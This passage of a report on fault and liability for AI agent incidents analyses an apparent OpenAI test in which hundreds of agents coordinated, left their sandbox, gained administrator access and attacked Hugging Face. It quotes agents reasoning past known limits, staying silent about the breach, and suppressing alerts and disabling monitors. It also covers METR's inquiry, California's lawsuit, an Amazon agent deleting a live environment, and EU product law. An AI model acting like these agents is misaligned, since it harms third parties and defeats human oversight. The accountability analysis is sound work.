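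OpenAI can fairly reply that the incident was new. It calls it the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an unauthorised attack, and staff who had never seen one could easily mistake the signs. It also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Novelty is a better excuse for the team in May than for the restart in July, because by July agents had reached the internet, gained administrator access and caused an outage. A competent organisation with OpenAI's resources would have considered those facts together before launching tens of thousands more agents.

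### Agents that recognised the boundary

METR had AI classifiers examine between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the attack outside the intended scope but went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. Another asked on the board for permission to email a researcher for access to a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Across all the transcripts, METR found between three and six cases in which an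 agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none of those agents did.

The agents wrote this before or during the attack, so it is better evidence about the design than the PocketOS agent's later list of broken rules. It also rules out the explanation that the agents attacked Hugging Face because they were unclear about the task's limits.

The models gave too little weight to those limits. The instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that they would fail if they used anything else. The threatened penalty was a lost point, which an agent with an impossible task would lose anyway. The product's instructions tell agents to avoid harmful actions whatever the score, which may be why they worked so much better in OpenAI's experiments. This explanation is a guess, because OpenAI changed the scaffolding and the instructions together and does not separate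 their effects.

The agents' silence about the misconduct is also a matter of design. One wrote that it was looking at a massive security breach, wondered whether it could notify someone and concluded, "No user." It didn't look for a way to report the breach. OpenAI's staff might have learned of the attack days earlier if agents had had an obvious place to report it and had been rewarded in training for doing so.

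### Which single change would have been enough

Several changes are candidates, and the evidence for them varies widely.

| Change | Evidence | Enough to prevent the break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for the package store | OpenAI removed the shared credential, and agents still got out on 8 July | No |
| Leaving out the never-solved tasks | They made up 93% of the tasks discussed, but agents had also gone looking for ways out during other blocked tasks in training | Quite possibly |
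| The product's instructions and scaffolding | Attempts fell to less than 1% of the earlier rate in preliminary experiments | Quite possibly |
| Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | OpenAI expects that its current system would have raised an alarm more than a day ahead | Only if staff had then stopped the runs |
| A sandbox with no way out | The agents needed the internet to reach Hugging Face | Yes, if it had held |
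| Keeping ExploitGym paused after 5 July | The attackers started running on or after 7 July | Yes, for as long as the pause lasted |

The figure for instructions and scaffolding is impressive, but the test was so large that a hundredfold reduction, if it had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, would still have left about seven. Those seven might have achieved little, because METR thinks the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone. Or one of them might still have found the Hugging Face credentials. Nobody can settle this by rerunning the incident with the main model, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted that model. OpenAI also does not name the model it used in its own experiments.

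Monitoring depends on how people respond to alerts. On 27 June an alert reached staff who understood much of what was happening, and they let the run continue. A better monitor would have alerted them again, but they could have made the same decision. Agents may also interfere with monitors. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

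A sandbox with no way out would have protected Hugging Face, but the recommendation to build one gives an engineer little to act on, because OpenAI thought it had closed the way out when it rebuilt the store. OpenAI's later decision to remove the store from this environment is more useful, because it takes away the service that agents had exploited.

Keeping the test paused is the surest of the changes, but a pause alone would only have delayed the trouble, because the next run would have used the same tasks and a model with the same tendencies. The pause needed to last until the people in charge knew that agents were cooperating across runs and looking for ways out, which some of their own staff could have told them.

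OpenAI might also have prevented the attack, without correcting any fault, by telling the agents that nobody would check how they obtained the secret code. Most of them would then have had little reason to search Hugging Face. They would have cheated quietly, and OpenAI would have overestimated how good they were at hacking.

The evidence supports finding both institutional and individual fault. Better tasks, instructions and review would have made the attack much less likely, and staff had at least two good opportunities to stop it with or without those improvements. The closest French case is *Anguet*, in which a post office's early closing and the violence of two employees together caused a broken leg. The comparison does not extend to who pays, because Hugging Face would have a claim against OpenAI whether the fault was institutional or individual.

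### What the two inquiries left out

The public knows much more about the agents than about the organisation that ran them, partly because of how OpenAI and METR agreed to divide the work. METR's investigators had seven questions to answer about the models, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they cooperated or hid their actions, and whether the nature of the test contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for repair. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern, both of which METR had included in an earlier general proposal for such inquiries.

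OpenAI also set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because agents gained administrator access that day, though METR had no mandate to confirm this. The team's observation in May therefore fell outside the period. The decision of 27 June and the restart of 7 July fell inside it, but none of the seven questions was about why people had made those decisions.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. These covered the vast majority of the agents on the main message board, but only one dated from before OpenAI rebuilt the store. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so the investigators left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they tended to adopt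 the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that the reading agents had lied.

One objection is that METR's inquiry was not fully independent, because OpenAI set its dates and could redact the report. METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that it was conscious that its conduct might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This influenced its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

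METR's reasons are good as long as companies can refuse to let investigators in. OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more data after METR pointed out gaps, and it might not have done either for a more hostile investigator. The arrangement mainly weakens the evidence on the institutional questions, because readers have only OpenAI's account of how its staff acted, while they can compare two separately written accounts of what the agents did.

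OpenAI says its report focuses on technical lessons, and in August 2026 the company was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents in training and testing. The report gives only a sentence or two each to the team in May, the advice of 27 June and the leaders who did not know about the message board. It does not give the reasons for the advice or describe what the responders told their managers. An investigator would need those details to decide whether the company lacked a rule, had one that staff ignored, or had one that was too vague to apply.

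In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI and contended that the model had operated without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The model was an internal prototype, although the office describes it as released, so tighter rules on releasing models would not by themselves have covered it.

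### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, its company OpenAI Group PBC and up to a hundred parties not yet named. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, the state alleges, OpenAI decided to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

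That argument combines both kinds of fault. The flawed environment is a design fault and the missing oversight is a process fault. The state also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's own report supports both parts of this allegation. Staff saw the agents' activity on 27 June and decided to carry on, then missed it between 8 and 19 July.

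The complaint is less accurate about how OpenAI found out. The state writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's report, Hugging Face announced the break-in publicly on 16 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face and discovered the connection. This sequence reflects slightly better on OpenAI's monitoring, though the alert still came six days after the attack had ended.

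Attorney General Rob Bonta goes further, calling the attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He also told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." The two technical reports are consistent with his description but do not prove it. They show that warnings failed to reach the right people, which can also happen in a cautious company. To prove that the culture was at fault, the state would need evidence of what managers rewarded and what they told staff who wanted to slow down.

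It may look for that evidence in other incidents. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by refusing to give details of all these incidents and by answering subpoenas largely with public material. The incidents would point to OpenAI's processes more than to one faulty design if they involved different models and tests, but they would be weaker evidence of this if most of them involved the research model and the package store.

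The state relies on two laws. One bans unfair competition and covers the state's claim that OpenAI deceived the public about safety. The other concerns public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers or obstructs the community. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), the state argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, give up profits from risky practices and repay money that others have lost. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. An order to change practices could address the institutional fault directly, whereas compensating Hugging Face would not.

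OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone reports that Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. He did not blame the agents, and California's AB 316 might prevent OpenAI from using that defence anyway.

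The point about other labs has some force on design. Reward hacking occurs in all current leading models, and METR notes reports of other companies' agents setting up improvised message boards. But a problem that the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee, which helps the state's case. The comparison with other labs also doesn't explain why OpenAI's staff let the run continue on 27 June, or why the tests resumed on 7 July before leaders knew about the message board.

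## When one employee is blamed for an agent's error

It would be hard to blame one employee for the break-in at Hugging Face, because several teams at OpenAI each missed part of what was happening. In smaller incidents, there is often an obvious person to blame, such as the employee who approved the agent's action, the engineer who set its permissions or the manager listed as its owner. That person may be at fault, but is also easy to blame for other people's decisions, because theirs may be the only name in the log.

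### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the person protects the reputation of the technology.

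One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on a reading that wrongly suggested there was too much water, and they shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times attributed it mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

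The operators made the accident worse, and Elish does not deny it. She objects that "human error" generally means the operator's error and leaves out the errors of the people who designed the control room or put off the repair.

An employee can end up with the blame even when nobody is looking for a scapegoat. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots responded wrongly. Elish explains that under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot officially counts as having malfunctioned. An approval step for an AI agent can have the same effect, because the software counts as having worked once it has shown the request to an employee.

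Elish studied press coverage and public perceptions of a few well-known accidents, so her work does not show how often operators are blamed. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians. Investigators had already spent months on the accidents when they became public. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to be blamed just after a publicised accident, when few people know the facts.

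### The Tempe crash

Elish began her paper with a crash in Tempe, Arizona, which investigators and courts have since examined in detail. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the system failed. Her job resembled that of an employee who supervises an AI agent today, though the technology was very different.

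The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found serious failings on both sides. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Vasquez had a television show streaming on her phone for the whole trip and spent nearly a third of it looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, Vasquez's lawyers disputed part of this, saying she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

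The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to watch for them. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn, and ignored her earlier positions each time it changed the label. When it calculated that a collision was imminent, it delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm. By then it could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed it not to use emergency braking just to make a crash less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because Volvo's radar and Uber's might have interfered with each other.

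Uber was also at fault as an institution. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In the few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Those cases were a warning that drivers were losing concentration, but Uber dealt with them individually, dismissing nine of the drivers and retraining the other nine.

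The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, instead emphasised an ineffective safety culture, calling the actions of both the driver and the driving system "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. But readers could easily take "probable cause" to mean that the NTSB blamed Vasquez.

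Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. In March 2019 that county's attorney, Sheila Polk, decided that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Polk (2019) gave no reasons in her letter, which she wrote eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings about Uber. She returned the case, and in September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

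At the sentencing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer answered that without a second employee in the car, a crash was only a matter of time. Both had a point. Many people in Vasquez's seat would have lost concentration. The NTSB writes that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and cites research showing that people get worse at noticing failures as they become rarer. But a comparable driver would not necessarily have broken a rule covered in training by streaming a television show. Under the substitution test, which compares her conduct with what a comparable colleague would have done, some of her inattention is therefore excusable, but not all of it.

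Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone because she had enough control to prevent the death, though she took more of the blame than her share of the faults justified. The French case of *Delville*, in which a lorry driver was drunk and his employer had neglected the brakes, is a close parallel. The judges in that case could make the driver and his employer each bear half of the compensation. A criminal court can convict both a company and its employee, but it cannot transfer part of the employee's sentence to the company.

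### Amazon and "user error"

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost access to the system for 13 hours. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, a Financial Times story (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), attributes this account to four people familiar with the matter.

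Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It added that the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved but calls this a coincidence. It also called the Financial Times's report of a second outage entirely false, then told GeekWire that the event had happened in a part of the company outside AWS.

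Most of what Amazon has disclosed about the "user error" concerns a permission process, although the phrase seems to describe a person. The company said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It does not say whether the engineer who used Kiro had any part in granting those permissions or in the failure to notice in time that they were too broad. Employees told the Financial Times that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people who ran them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

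The changes Amazon made afterwards also suggest a weakness in the process. It trained staff and required peer review for access to live systems. If Amazon had thought the problem was just one careless engineer, it could have dealt with that engineer and left the rules alone.

Amazon is right that excessive permissions are dangerous with any tool, and an engineer could have deleted the same environment by hand. This supports a finding of a design fault, since whoever set the permissions made a specific choice that would have been risky without AI too. But the agent may still have made a difference, because an engineer with the same access might have fixed the original problem without deleting anything. As at PocketOS, the damage required both the access and the agent's decision to use it.

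By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it takes any action. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests that somebody had turned these requests off or approved them in advance. "User error" is a fair description if the individual engineer did this against a rule that colleagues followed, but not if the whole team worked that way. It is still not known which was the case. Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely. The target may have made slower, more careful use less attractive, although it did not require anyone to skip a check.

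Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to attribute the error to the user rather than the product. That fits Elish's account, in which people see the technology as faultless and the operator as the faulty part. The fit is only partial because Amazon has not publicly named the engineer, and neither Amazon nor the Financial Times mentions any punishment.

Amazon described a later incident more usefully. In March 2026 it said that an engineer in its retail business had followed inaccurate advice, which an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It again called this a user error, but it conceded that its own systems had allowed the error to have a "broader impact" than it should have. An investigator can act on that description because it identifies a page to correct and a missing limit on the damage. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally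 listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference was removed before a meeting. Whoever removed it may have been correcting a mistake or protecting the tools. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI.

### Workers who answer for AI decisions

An employee can also end up defending an AI system's decision without having approved anything. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers who had used an AI system in their jobs for three months or more. Six of them worked in healthcare, and the other ten were split equally between finance and management. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace and included a demonstration of the system.

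The bank employees were in the most awkward position, because an automated system approved or refused loans and they had to explain the result to customers. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog post that summarises the study, one of them said that the system makes the decision but "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." The doctors could reject their software's suggestions and made the final decision themselves. In the management group, nobody had to follow the software's schedule or recommendation, but it became the default, and one participant said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending."

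Lee and colleagues call the bank employees' problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers remain answerable for outcomes after some or all of the authority to decide has moved to the AI system. They found that the employees needed explanations they could pass on to customers and alternatives they could offer.

The study is good evidence that such jobs exist, but it can't show how common they are. The researchers chose the three sectors for contrast, and each role came from a single sector, so some of what they attribute to the AI system's role may be due to the sector, such as banking or medicine. The systems were mostly scoring, scheduling and diagnostic software, not agents that act through tools. A second coder checked part of the material and agreed closely on how to label the workers' remarks, but the team derived the three roles through comparison and discussion.

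The asymmetry is also older than AI. Bank clerks have long had to explain refusals that came from head office, but they could, at least in principle, ask a colleague there for the reason. By contrast, one of the interviewed bank employees said that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark."

Research with a different design supports this. SmarterArticles reports that Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and described their findings in Harvard Business Review in July 2026. They found that employers expected workers to justify AI decisions the workers had not made. Having to explain a decision often became pressure to go along with it when workers had no chance to learn from the people who heard their explanations.

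Both studies support the claim that organisations make people answerable for a system without giving them the power to change its decisions. A moral crumple zone can form under that condition, but neither study shows that one did, because neither followed up an accident to see whom the employer punished.

### The case for and against a named owner

Much management advice recommends making one named person accountable for each agent. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group published the views of an international panel of AI experts on the statement, "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles, 55% of the 29 respondents agreed, 17% strongly agreed, 10% were neutral, and 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed.

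The vote measures the opinion of a small, selected group, not whether such governance has failed anywhere. The statement also combines a question about language and blame with one about risk. On the first, Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned that talk of agents "deciding" helps firms and governments escape responsibility. On the second, Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would not treat agents as autonomous for high-stakes decisions but thought it might be fine in other contexts. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University rejected the statement.

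The article that accompanied the vote gives organisations two pieces of advice that are hard to combine: to "name a human accountable for every decision", and to govern the whole system, including the developer, the deployer and the people who decided what the agent would be used for. SmarterArticles objects that naming someone is much easier than building a working system of shared responsibility. Organisations may therefore do the first and neglect the second. The named person may be an employee who signed off on an agent they did not design, could not fully inspect and had little power to stop.

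There is still a good case for naming a responsible owner. When the tests resumed in the OpenAI incident, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know what staff had learned about the agents' messages in May and June. A test owner whose job was to collect such reports might have put them together. A named owner also gives an injured customer or a regulator someone to question, and makes it harder for a company to claim that the agent acted by itself.

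Much of the dispute disappears if "accountable" means only having a duty to explain what happened and repair the harm, whether or not one is to blame. In the kettle case, the retailer could reasonably ask the refund agent's owner why the wrong customers got the money, but not dismiss that employee because nobody read another department's mailbox.

The owner also needs enough authority to carry out the duty. One test is whether the owner could have paused the agent, narrowed its permissions or delayed its launch without asking somebody who would probably have refused. If not, the person who would have refused is a better candidate for owner.

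This tends to move ownership up the hierarchy, but often no single person has both the knowledge and the power to prevent failures. An executive who owns 200 agents can stop any of them but knows little about each one, while the engineer who works with an agent every day may be unable to postpone a launch. An organisation that makes only the engineer the owner will get good explanations of its failures but may not prevent many. If only the executive is the owner, warnings have to reach someone who has little contact with the agent.

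### Approving hundreds of actions a day

Organisations often rely on an approver to keep an agent under control, but whether the approver has any control depends on how much they have to approve and what they can see. Suppose an employee has two hours a day to approve 400 actions, which leaves 18 seconds for each. If one action in a thousand would do harm and the employee catches 80% of those, they will still approve a harmful action every 12 or 13 working days on average.

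- The agent proposes 100,000 actions in a year of 250 working days, and 100 of them are harmful.
- The employee stops 80 of these and approves the other 20.

These numbers are invented, but they show why investigating each approval separately can be misleading. For each of the 20, an investigator could say that the employee had the information, had the power to refuse and clicked "approve" anyway. Yet the organisation could have predicted about 20 such errors when it set the workload. An equally good replacement would make about 20 more the next year.

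A more reliable agent would not necessarily solve the problem. If its harmful actions fell to one in ten thousand, the employee would review one about every 25 working days. According to research the NTSB cites, people notice failures less reliably when they are this rare, so the employee might well catch fewer than 80% of them. Total harm could still fall because the agent would take fewer harmful actions, but the employee would contribute less to safety and be just as easy to blame.

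An approver has one advantage over Vasquez, because an approval step stops the agent until somebody responds, whereas she had to notice a danger while the car kept moving. High volume doesn't always take away a reviewer's control either. Radiologists look at many scans a day and remain in control of their diagnoses, because they have the training to disagree with the software and can see the same image it analysed.

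Approval gives an employee control over an agent's actions only if the employee can see what separates a good action from a bad one, has time to look at it, and can refuse without having to justify every refusal. An employee who sees only a total and a button does not meet the first condition, even if few requests arrive. In the management jobs that Lee and colleagues studied, the freedom to refuse was weak. Where any of these conditions is missing, an approval proves only that the employee was present, and the first place to look for fault is the decision to rely on approvals.

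### When the fault is the employee's own

Employees can still be at fault. French law treats a fault as personal when the act falls outside the service, is done from malice or private interest, or is exceptionally serious. These grounds give a rough guide for people who work with AI agents, although French judges have not laid down such a guide and courts elsewhere use other rules.

| What the employee did | Likely finding |
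|---|---|
| Took a bribe to approve inflated invoices that an agent had prepared | Personal fault, for private gain |
| Rewrote an agent's instructions before leaving the company so that it would delete customer files | Personal fault, as sabotage |
| Switched off the approval step against a rule that colleagues followed, knowing that the agent could delete live data | Personal fault if the breach was grave enough |
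| Switched off the approval step because the whole team did, with the manager's knowledge | Institutional fault |
| Missed one harmful action among hundreds | Institutional fault if the workload made such misses predictable, and otherwise perhaps nobody's |

Disabling a safeguard is the hardest case because the same act can mean very different things. An investigator needs to know what the employee understood about the danger, whether the job was possible with the safeguard on, and what managers did when they found out that others had disabled it. A written ban proves little if everyone ignored it and the company rewarded the resulting speed. In the Corsican case, French courts held that a colonel who burned down restaurants under orders had committed only a service fault, so an employee who turned off approvals on a manager's instructions would have a strong defence.

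Even if the employee committed a real personal fault, the victim could still claim the whole loss from the organisation under the French rule. How much the employer could then recover from the employee would depend on the employer's own conduct. An engineer who forged a colleague's approval to get access would resemble Laruelle, who tricked the guard into letting an army car out and had to repay everything. But if one unguarded setting allowed any engineer to switch off every safeguard, the employer would have contributed to the loss through its own fault, as the ministry did when it sent Delville out in a vehicle with bad brakes.

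## When the faulty design was another company's

An employee who switches off a safeguard works for the organisation that has to pay for the damage, but a separate company usually built the agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report for insurers, puts the share of AI deployments that depend on three model providers at over 80%. An investigator may therefore trace an error to a choice that nobody at the deployer made or could have changed.

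### What remains the deployer's own doing

Suppose the retailer in the kettle case bought its refund agent from another company, which had set it to pick one product and continue when two have the same name. The retailer still chose the agent, instructed it, set its permissions and ignored the reports about it.

Each company can commit either kind of fault. The developer's default is a design fault, and if the developer did nothing after other retailers complained about it, the developer committed an institutional fault as well. The retailer may also have bought the agent carelessly. It cannot inspect how a developer trained a model, but it can test the agent before signing.

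The French analogy is weaker here. A public body hires, instructs and disciplines its officials, and the French rules on recourse developed for officials who could seldom repay much. A supplier is a separate company, often far larger than its customer. It can afford to pay, but it also writes the contract and can use it to limit its liability.

### Two claims for one loss

A second invented case shows the victim's options. A landlord uses an AI agent, bought from a developer, to control the heating in a block of flats. During a January frost the agent turns the heating off in one flat, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins €9,000 worth of the tenant's furniture. The landlord had ignored two earlier messages about cold radiators.

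The tenant can claim that the landlord was careless, that the developer's product was defective, or both.

| | Fault claim against the landlord | Defective-product claim against the developer, under the new EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| What the tenant must show | The landlord took too little care, and this caused the damage | The agent was not as safe as people may expect, and this caused the damage |
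| Is having taken care a defence? | Yes | No, though the law lists some other defences |
| Who can claim | People and companies | People only |
| Losses covered | National law decides, and may include lost money | Injury, damage to property not used solely for work, loss of private data |
| Help with proof | National law decides | Disclosure orders and presumptions |

The developer owes the tenant the same amount even though the landlord was careless too. It may owe less if the tenant was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a warning to turn off the water.

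### The revised Product Liability Directive

The rules in the right-hand column come from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive. They apply to products that reach the EU market, or go into service there, after 8 December 2026. Software now counts as a product. According to the directive's preamble, this includes AI systems and software that customers use online, and AI providers count as manufacturers. People who publish free open-source software outside any business are not liable for it, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is.

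A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Judges must consider how people could be expected to use the product, what it may learn after its release, which other products it is likely to work with, and its cybersecurity. A better version released later does not by itself prove a defect, so a developer is not liable merely because its next model makes fewer errors.

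A defect in this sense is broader than a design fault. To find a design fault, an investigator has to name a specific choice, and nobody has identified the training choice that led the agent at PocketOS to use a credential it had come across. A court could still find an agent defective because it behaves unsafely, without learning why. A product claim is similar in this way to a claim for service fault in French law, where the victim doesn't have to name a culprit.

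One defence open to the developer is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is what was knowable, so this defence does not help a developer that failed to look. Another is that the defect arose after the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect came from software within the developer's control, or from the lack of a safety update the developer could have supplied. Because developers can update most agents at any time, this second defence will rarely help them.

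When one company's model runs inside another company's agent, both companies can be liable. The model's maker is liable as the manufacturer of a component if the model was defective and made the agent defective. It is not liable if the defect came from the agent's design or from instructions that the agent's builder gave the maker.

A deployer can also become a manufacturer, for instance by selling a bought agent under its own name. It also becomes one if it substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Ordinary configuration should not count as substantial modification, because developers sell agents for customers to configure. Connecting a heating agent to the building's gas valves might count, if the connection created a new danger and the developer had neither foreseen nor authorised it.

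#### Easier proof

The tenant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier. If the tenant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective. It must also presume a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Turning off the heating in an occupied flat during a frost seems to be such a malfunction. Once the defect is established, the court must presume that it caused any damage typical of such a defect.

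Another presumption is meant for technically complex cases. If the tenant still finds it excessively difficult after disclosure to prove a defect, or its link to the damage, they need to show only that it is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps with a log showing that the landlord had set the minimum temperature to zero.

These rules give a developer less reason to hide its records, but they may do little about records it didn't keep. The duty to disclose covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer that deleted its logs after 30 days may have nothing to hand over.

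#### Losses outside the directive

The directive would cover few of the agent incidents of 2026, even if they had happened in the EU after the deadline. Only people can claim, and PocketOS and Hugging Face are companies. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the owner uses it privately too. The kettle customers are people, but they lost only money, and the directive does not cover pure economic loss unless it follows from injury, property damage or lost data. It also does not cover discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own.

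The tenant's furniture is covered, as are family photographs that an agent deletes from a home computer. If the owner can restore the photographs from a backup for free, there may be no loss to compensate. For most harm done by office agents, victims must still rely on contract law or show that somebody was at fault.

### Missed deadlines and a withdrawn proposal

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's late-summer survey of all 27 states, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts. Seven, including France, had taken first steps but not published a draft, and the firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

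Some states have acted since. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the law passed and applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a new law on 19 November, but the proposed starting date is 1 January 2027, about three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag, 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament as of 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

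Until a state passes a law implementing the directive, victims there generally cannot rely on it against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

The national laws will also differ somewhat. Finland will not let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but Germany will, except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to obtain the presumption for complex cases. The law firm Reed Smith doubts that the directive allows this, and courts may have to decide.

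In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims in which victims have to prove fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. In *Les systèmes d’intelligence artificielle autonomes mettent-ils en crise les régimes classiques*, a master's thesis on Belgian and European law, Meunier (2026) thinks the disclosure rules and presumptions of the Product Liability Directive fill part of the gap.

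They fill the gap only for defective products. A rejected job applicant or a customer who has lost money still has to prove fault under national law, without the help that the withdrawn directive would have given. National alternatives can be narrow too. Since 2025, Belgium's rule on liability for defective things in one's care has covered only physical things, so Meunier concludes that it excludes AI that is purely software.

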